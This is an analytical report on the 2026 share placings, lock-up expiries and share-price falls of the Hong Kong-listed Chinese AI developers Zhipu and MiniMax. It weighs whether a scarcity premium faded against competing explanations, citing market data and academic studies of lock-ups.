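A less flattering reading is that both boards may have thought their shares were overpriced. Directors know more about a company than outside investors do, and they have the most reason to issue shares when they think the price is too high. Both boards sold as soon as the rules allowed, at sizeable discounts, and neither gave existing shareholders the chance to buy in proportion to their holdings. The founders did not sell their own shares, but this is not reassuring because they were still locked up.

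But a company with large spending plans that has been unable to issue shares for six months might well sell some on the first possible day, whatever it thinks of the price. Zhipu also used only 22% of its mandate to issue shares. MiniMax raised 41% of its money from bonds that it must repay if the shares stay below HK$335. Directors who were sure the shares were overpriced would probably have sold more shares instead, though buyers may not have wanted them.

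Investors' reactions were inconclusive. Zhipu's shares rose 11% on the day it announced its sale. MiniMax's fell nearly 10% on the day of its announcement, but its early investors had also just become free to sell. The sales strongly suggest that both boards found the prices acceptable, but they are only weak evidence that the boards privately thought the shares were overpriced.

### MiniMax's request to issue more

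In the August circular, MiniMax also asked shareholders for permission to issue more shares. The placing and the bonds had used 87.69% of the June mandate, leaving room for 7.7 million shares. The proposed new mandate would allow up to 69.8 million, which would make up 16.67% of the company if all were issued.

The vote was set for 15 September. Yan and the companies he controls could not vote in favour, so approval depended on the other shareholders, whose stakes a new issue would dilute.

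MiniMax's board said that without a new mandate it would have little room to raise money from shares until its next annual meeting, expected in mid-June 2027. It argued that bank loans would cost interest and that a rights issue, which offers new shares to all existing shareholders in proportion to their holdings, would be slower and more expensive. It had no concrete plan to use the mandate. Still, the request came six weeks after the July sales, with 94% of that money unspent, so shareholders had reason to expect that MiniMax might issue more shares soon. The bonds make this more likely, because MiniMax may have to repay them in 2027, and it plans to have spent most of the July money by the end of that year.

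### The planned Shanghai listings

Both companies also plan to list in Shanghai and sell A shares, which trade in mainland China. Zhipu was pursuing a mainland listing before it chose Hong Kong. Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Zhipu appointed China International Capital Corporation to prepare it for the offering and registered for tutoring, the bank coaching that regulators require before a company applies to list. By July 2025 it was considering a move to Hong Kong to raise about US$300 million, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Challenger Zhipu Said to Weigh Shifting IPO to Hong Kong* (2025).

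Zhipu's shareholders approved the A-share offering on 22 June 2026, at the meeting that granted the general mandate. On 7 July, the last day of the cornerstones' lock-up, Zhipu denied press reports that it had withdrawn its tutoring registration. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Clarification Announcement* (2026) attributed the reports to apparent "malicious market speculation" and confirmed that the tutoring was complete. Zhipu's next steps are to apply to the exchange and register with the securities regulator. It hoped to raise 15 billion yuan (about HK$17 billion) from the A-share offering, a little over half of what the placing raised.

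MiniMax announced its plan for a mainland listing in June too. Its board did not mention the plan in August when it compared other ways of raising funds, which may mean that it did not expect the listing to bring in money soon.

New A shares would dilute every shareholder but would not add to the free float in Hong Kong, because investors cannot sell them there. They could still reduce the scarcity premium by giving mainland investors another way to buy the same companies. A Shanghai listing could eventually give the owners of Zhipu's 224.5 million unlisted shares a market to sell in.

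## Whether the scarcity premium faded

Between 14 May and 4 December 2026, Zhipu's share price fell 68%, from about HK$1,116 to about HK$358. MiniMax's fell 81%, from about HK$825 to about HK$156. The end of a scarcity premium could have caused these falls, but so could other events in those months. Investors sold many kinds of AI shares, competitors released strong models, and Zhipu's profit margin shrank.

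### Three signs of a fading premium

If a shortage of tradable shares had held prices up, investors should have traded more shares once the shortage ended, and short sellers should have paid less to borrow them. Prices should also have fallen relative to expected sales, by more than other news explains.

| | Zhipu, May | Zhipu, latest | MiniMax, May | MiniMax, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free float, millions of shares | 17.4 | 62.8 | 17.1 | 242.3 |
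| Trading | about HK$1.6 billion a day | over HK$6 billion by 10:30 on 4 December | no figure | nearly HK$7 billion by 10:30 on 4 December |
| Annual borrow fee | 27% | no figure | 39% | no figure |
| Share price | HK$1,116 | HK$358 | HK$825 | HK$156 |
| Market value as a multiple of sales | 225 | 75 | 143 | 30 |

(The latest free floats are those after the July placings. Sales are revenue for the first half of 2026, doubled. December closing prices come from reported percentage changes.)

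The 4 December trading figures in now.com財經's *【輪證泰度】MiniMax公布新模型M4 兩日飆逾六成* (2026) cover an exceptional morning after MiniMax released a new model, so short-sale figures from September are a fairer comparison with May. Investors traded roughly 1.2 million Zhipu shares on an average day in May. On 4 September short sellers alone sold 1.3 million, so total trading must have been well above its May level.

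The borrow fee is the most direct measure of scarcity, but no figure is available for either company after May. Indirect evidence suggests that borrowing became easier. Short sellers sold 1.9 million MiniMax shares on 4 September, equal to 11% of the company's free float before July. Put warrants were rare in May, but by December the broker Huatai was promoting one on each company.

The last row of the table values the companies on the same sales at both dates, so it shows how much less investors were paying for each dollar of revenue. The multiple fell by two thirds at Zhipu and by almost four fifths at MiniMax. Analysts' current sales forecasts would be a better yardstick, but no recent average is available. (The ratios Yu and Vishnoi reported in May, about 410 for Zhipu and just over 600 for MiniMax, are hard to reproduce. Revenue for 2025 gives nearly the same two numbers the other way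 round.)

All three signs are therefore consistent with a fading premium in the available data. The last condition, that other news should not explain the lower price, is the difficult one.

### Zhipu's fall in July

| 2026 | Zhipu (HK$) | MiniMax (HK$) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | – | 222.60 |
| 16 July | 1,548 | – |
| 17 July | 1,107 | – |
| 20 July | 890.50 | – |
| 14 August | about 1,310 (average of short sales) | – |
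| 4 September | about 1,102 (average of short sales) | about 371 (average of short sales) |
| 8 September | about 953 (average of short sales) | about 336 (average of short sales) |
| Early October | 626.50 | – |
| 24 November | 319 | – |
| 2 December | about 341 | about 111 |
| 4 December | about 358 | about 156 |
| 7 December | – | 175.20 (midday) |

(Prices are closing prices unless marked.)

By 16 July Zhipu's shares were below the HK$1,588 placing price. 孙媛 (2026) reported in *智谱股价大跌28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿* that they fell 28.49% the next day, cutting the company's market value by HK$205 billion. On Monday 20 July they fell another 20% to HK$890.50, which left Zhipu worth HK$415 billion, less than a third of its June peak. Buyers in the placing had lost 44% in a week.

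At the same time, the main Hong Kong and mainland share indices fell to new lows on 17 July, led by AI computing, semiconductor and memory chip stocks. Moonshot AI, a private Chinese competitor, also released Kimi K3, an open model that took first place on the programming leaderboard Code Arena.

Some investors had been preparing for weeks to leave the sector. Bloomberg's *China hedge funds that won big on AI start looking for exits* quotes fund managers' letters from May. Hunjin Capital had sold some AI shares where it thought opinion was too uniform, and Shanghai Everlead Capital had trimmed its holdings in optical communications and chip packaging. These letters concern AI suppliers more than model developers, so they are better evidence of the market's mood than of why investors sold Zhipu shares.

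In *智谱股价跌破1000港元关口* (可杨, 2026), 盘和林, an economist who advises China's industry ministry, partly attributed the fall in Zhipu's share price to the end of scarcity. He said the small float had amplified investors' enthusiasm, and the price moved back towards the company's real value as more shares became tradable. 胡延平, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, attributed the fall more to the general decline in AI shares and to competition. He thought China's leading developers now overtook one another so often that none could keep a technical advantage for long.

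The timing favours 胡's view. Zhipu's cornerstone shares came out of lock-up on 8 July, and the share price rose for two days. It collapsed on the day of a market-wide sell-off, just after a competitor's launch. Investors had received the 19.8 million placing shares on 13 July, which may have made the fall worse, since many of them now faced a loss and had not agreed to hold their shares.

The larger float did not make the shares less volatile either. On 21 July Zhipu was up nearly 30% at one point, according to National Business Daily's *港股大模型概念短线走高，MINIMAX涨逾15%，智谱涨逾5%* (2026). The price had moved by about 20% or more on three trading days in a row, even though 3.6 times as many shares were free to trade as in June. Hong and colleagues' model predicts smaller price swings when a float grows.

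### MiniMax's recovery and the September retreat

MiniMax did much better than Zhipu over the summer. On 4 September, short sellers sold MiniMax shares at an average of about HK$371, slightly above the HK$363 close on the eve of the lock-up expiry. The price had risen by two thirds from its 13 July close and recovered all of July's loss.

This weakens the case that July's fall was a permanent adjustment to a larger supply, because the released and newly issued shares were all still outstanding. Either much of the fall was a temporary reaction to uncertainty about who would sell, or later good news outweighed the extra supply. 东方财富网's *港股AI大模型双雄重挫逾13% 卖空数据创阶段新高* (2026) reported some good news for MiniMax, which JPMorgan thought had benefited from price increases by a major competitor and from its new video model, Hailuo H3. JPMorgan still preferred Zhipu because it expected the strongest models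 to withstand cheap competition.

The recovery was uneven. On the morning of 18 August both companies' shares fell more than 13%. DeepSeek had changed its prices the week before, and short selling had already increased. On 14 August investors shorted 885,200 Zhipu shares worth HK$1.16 billion, the most since 9 July, and 1.55 million MiniMax shares. On 21 August both companies' shares were rising by more than 11%.

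Zhipu published its half-year results at the end of August. Revenue was five times the year-earlier figure, but gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell from 50% to 26.4%. Gross profit was therefore only about 2.6 times the year-earlier figure, at roughly RMB252 million. The adjusted loss widened from RMB1.75 billion to RMB1.96 billion, according to *GLM-5.4 之后，智谱离赚钱近了吗？* (张贝贝, 2026), although the unadjusted loss narrowed.

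Zhipu's lower gross margin could explain much of the third sign, the fall in its sales multiple from 225 in May to 75 in December. An investor who values gross profit would pay about half as much for a dollar of revenue at a 26.4% margin as at 50%. If investors in May expected the old margin, the lower margin alone would have cut the multiple to about 119. A lost scarcity premium may have contributed to the remaining fall of about 37%, but so may stronger competition and the general decline in AI shares.

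In early September Zhipu's share price fell from above HK$1,100 to about HK$920, while short selling dropped by about half. Between 4 and 8 September, daily short sales fell from 1.31 million to 672,900 shares at Zhipu and from 1.89 million to 857,100 at MiniMax. 财联社 thought short sellers were taking profits and feared a sudden policy in favour of AI companies. The daily figures cannot confirm this, but they show that the price decline continued without an increase in shorting. Zhipu's short sales on 8 September were still well above the 178,900 shares shorted on 22 June, when its price was near its peak.

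### From September to December

Both companies' shares fell sharply on 14 September, the first trading day after the 60-day ban on new issues that Zhipu had accepted in its placing. Yicai linked the falls to new financing and to signs of a slowdown at large companies abroad. A self-published post on the finance site Eastmoney, *智谱万亿过山车* (2026), puts the total Zhipu had raised since January at HK$75.6 billion. The offering and the July placing account for about HK$36 billion of that. If the post is right, Zhipu raised some HK$39 billion more by early October, and its free float may now be larger than 62.8 million shares.

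The same post gives a share price of HK$626.50 at the start of October, 79% below the June high. On 10 November, Zhipu announced that it would spend up to HK$4 billion buying back shares. By 24 November, the price had fallen to HK$319. At that price, the full HK$4 billion would buy 12.5 million shares, almost two thirds of the number Zhipu sold in July, and is about an eighth of what that sale raised.

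张贝贝 noted that Zhipu's shares rose 32% on the next trading day after the release of GLM-5.2 in June, but fell 6.23% after GLM-5.4 in November. A much larger float could explain a weaker response but is unlikely to explain a fall, and the news was also different. GLM-5.4 has as many parameters as GLM-5 and gains depth by running 28 of its layers twice. This saves on training but makes each answer more expensive to compute, and Zhipu's margin had already halved.

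MiniMax's recovery did not last, and by 2 December its shares cost about HK$111, a third less than cornerstone investors had paid in January. The company then released its M4 model, which ranked first among open models on several tests of programming and related work, according to National Business Daily's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026). The shares rose 19% on 3 December. The next morning they were up almost 48%, at HK$195.80, but they closed the day up about 17%. 伊万 (2026) reported in *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* that they traded at HK$175.20 around midday on 7 December, up another 12%.

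MiniMax also joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index that day. Tracker funds would normally have bought at the close on 4 December, but the shares had lost most of their morning gain by then. As in June, the funds' purchases were too small to offset selling by other investors.

MiniMax's share price rose 76% from the close on 2 December to the high on 4 December. About 240 million of its shares could trade at the time, or about 90 million if every holder who had promised in July not to sell kept that promise. A small float magnifies price moves, but MiniMax's price could evidently move sharply without one.

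### MiniMax and Stock Connect

MiniMax could join Stock Connect on about 6 August at the earliest. Eligible companies join only when the mainland exchanges add them to their lists, and it is unclear whether the exchanges added MiniMax.

The price pattern would fit an August entry. Yuan Mei had said in July that MiniMax lacked mainland buyers, and MiniMax then outperformed Zhipu until early September. Its short sales also stayed above a million shares a day from 6 August, as they might if trading had become easier for both buyers and sellers. But JPMorgan attributed the gains to competitors' prices and the video model, and 东方财富网 does not mention southbound buying.

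Zhipu's experience is a reason not to expect much from an entry. It joined on 8 June and lost 20% in two trading days, according to 龚进辉 (2026) in *智谱股价近乎腰斩背后*. He thought earlier buyers had been waiting to sell to the newcomers.

### What studies of lock-up expiries found

The standard study is Laura Field and Gordon Hanka's *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001). It covers 1,948 lock-ups, most lasting 180 days, at American companies that listed between 1988 and 1997. Over the three days around the expiry, share prices fell an average of 1.5% relative to the market. Trading volume rose 40% and stayed higher. Both effects were much larger at companies with venture capital backers, who sold more aggressively than executives and other shareholders.

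*Venture Capital and IPO Lockup Expiration* (Bradley, Jordan and colleagues, 2001) studied 2,529 American companies from the same decade and also found that losses were concentrated among venture-backed companies. Within that group, the largest losses were at technology companies and at those whose shares had risen most since listing. MiniMax fits this description closely. Zhipu's shares had risen even more, but its venture investors could not sell until January, and its price did not fall on the day of the July expiry.

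There is less evidence on Hong Kong's cornerstone investors. The anonymous adviser compared 153 companies but did not measure prices. The adviser found less trading after the lock-up expiry, while Field and Hanka found more. The results probably differ because Field and Hanka compared trading after the expiry with the weeks before it, while the adviser compared it with the first month after listing.

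American lock-ups also mostly cover founders, staff and early backers, whereas cornerstone investors buy at the offer price only six months before their lock-up expires. The American averages are therefore a better guide to MiniMax's release than to Zhipu's.

### Why a fall on a known date is a puzzle

Suppose everyone knows that a share priced at HK$100 on Monday will cost HK$85 on Thursday, when a lock-up ends. Owners would sell and buyers would wait until the price was close to HK$85, so it would not fall on Thursday itself. More or fewer shares might reach the market than investors expected. These surprises should cancel out across many companies, but an average fall of 1.5% means that they did not.

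Part of the answer is that a small fall is hard to exploit. At a borrow fee of 39% a year, shorting MiniMax for three days costs about 0.3% of the share's value, before trading costs. An average fall would then earn the trader at most 1.2%, on a share that often moves by 10% in a day. Few traders would take that risk on a single company, and shares in many newly listed companies are hard to borrow at all.

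This cannot explain MiniMax's 18% fall on 9 July. A trader who expected such a fall could have paid the May fee for a week, about 0.75%, and still made a large profit. The release was expected, since Chan had reported two days earlier that the wave of expiries would release US$11.5 billion of shares. But buyers may have trusted the shareholders' promises to hold.

Much of a lock-up expiry's effect can also come before the expiry itself. Holders of free shares can sell before the locked-up holders are able to. *“大模型双雄”领头 港股迎解禁高峰* (Shanghai Securities News, 2026) describes this as jumping the gun. Zhipu's shares fell more than 30% in the ten trading days before its expiry and then rose 13%, so a study of the three days around 8 July would record a gain and miss the earlier fall.

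Starting the measurement earlier lets in more unrelated news. Zhipu's price had more than doubled in the ten days before that decline began, so some of the fall was probably a reversal of the June rally. Owners of free shares liked the company enough to buy it, which limits how many will sell before the lock-up expires. Prices can therefore adjust partly before that date and partly on it.

### Other Hong Kong expiries that summer

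The July expiries came as many other Hong Kong-listed shares were due for release. Shanghai Securities News counted 84 Hong Kong offerings in the first half of 2026 and put the shares due for release in the second half at HK$873 billion, up 168% on the year before. Over HK$201 billion of that was due in July, at 17 companies, and Zhipu and MiniMax made up about half of the July total.

Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Unisound would be natural comparisons, but without reliable figures for their release sizes and price changes, they can't show whether the scarcity premium faded. Biren and Iluvatar CoreX, which design AI chips, listed within a week of Zhipu. Unisound, a Chinese speech software company, listed in June 2025, so the one-year ban on share sales by its early holders ended just before the July wave.

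GigaDevice, a memory-chip designer, is better documented. It was due to release 14.39 million shares from lock-up on 13 July. By 8 July its Hong Kong shares had risen 377% from their offer price of HK$162, which implies a price of about HK$773. On 4 December they traded at about HK$290.

| | Shares released | Value at the 8 July close | First-day change | Change from 8 July to 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
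| Zhipu | 25.7 million | HK$47 billion | +13% | –80% |
| MiniMax | about 190 million | HK$69 billion | –18% | –57% |
| GigaDevice | 14.4 million | HK$11 billion | no figure | –62% |

(GigaDevice's fall would be smaller if the company has split its shares since July. Its December price is from the morning.)

By December the ranking of the three falls was the opposite of what a simple supply theory predicts. MiniMax had by far the largest release and the smallest fall. GigaDevice fell more than MiniMax, although investors could buy its Shanghai shares long before January. A general decline in AI and chip shares probably accounts for a good part of each fall.

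However, the result depends on the starting date. Measured from mid-May, MiniMax lost 81% and Zhipu 68%. Investors may have marked MiniMax down before its large release of shares in July and then begun to do the same with Zhipu, whose large release is due in January 2027. 张贝贝 named that release as one of three pressures on Zhipu's price in November. This explanation would be more convincing if somebody had predicted the pattern.

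A sample this small can reveal only very large effects. If a share typically moves 8% a day, it typically moves about 14% over three days for reasons unrelated to its lock-up. Distinguishing an average effect of 1.5% from that noise would take around 350 companies. Detecting an effect of 15% would take only about four, provided their prices moved independently. The prices of companies in one industry whose lock-ups end in the same week do not move independently.

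### Scarce shares or scarce companies

If the premium came partly from the rarity of listed AI developers, listings by competitors should have shrunk it. The release of Kimi K3 probably lowered what investors expected Zhipu to earn, but it should not have reduced the scarcity premium, because its developer, Moonshot, was still private and investors had no new stock to buy.

StepFun, Moonshot and Baichuan, the three Chinese developers that HSBC expected to list, do not seem to have started trading in Hong Kong by early December. Market reports such as *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%* (马原, 2026) still treated Zhipu and MiniMax as the city's pair of model developers. DeepSeek was also private in July, when it was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about US$71 billion.

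The most important new listing was Anthropic's, on Nasdaq in November. Its shares opened 36% above the offer price, at a market value of nearly US$1.5 trillion, according to headlines in National Business Daily. International funds that had bought Zhipu for lack of alternatives could now buy shares in one of the world's leading developers. Mainland investors did not gain this option, because Stock Connect gives them access only to Hong Kong shares.

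Zhipu's shares were down 10% on the morning of 20 November, shortly after Anthropic's debut. This drop is poor evidence that investors were switching to Anthropic, because the American indices had just dropped more than 2%, South Korean shares fell more than 4%, and the Hong Kong shares of the games company NetEase were down almost 18%. Zhipu had also lost nearly four fifths of its peak value by the start of October, before Anthropic listed.

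Investors could anticipate the listings, as they could the lock-up expiries. In July market participants were already telling Shanghai Securities News that several more Chinese developers might list in Hong Kong and end the two companies' rarity. In September the investment bank Jefferies cut its valuation of Zhipu's cloud business from 50 times sales to 30, in line with similar companies abroad. This is the clearest sign that investors were paying less for rarity, because Jefferies based the cut on the valuations of comparable companies, not on Zhipu's float. Applying the same 40% cut to Zhipu's whole share price in early September gives about HK$660, close to the price a month later.

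财联社 reported that investors' preference was shifting from independent developers to large internet companies with their own cloud services, computing power and customers. Alibaba and Tencent were already listed in Hong Kong, so independent developers were scarce only while investors considered the internet giants a poor substitute.
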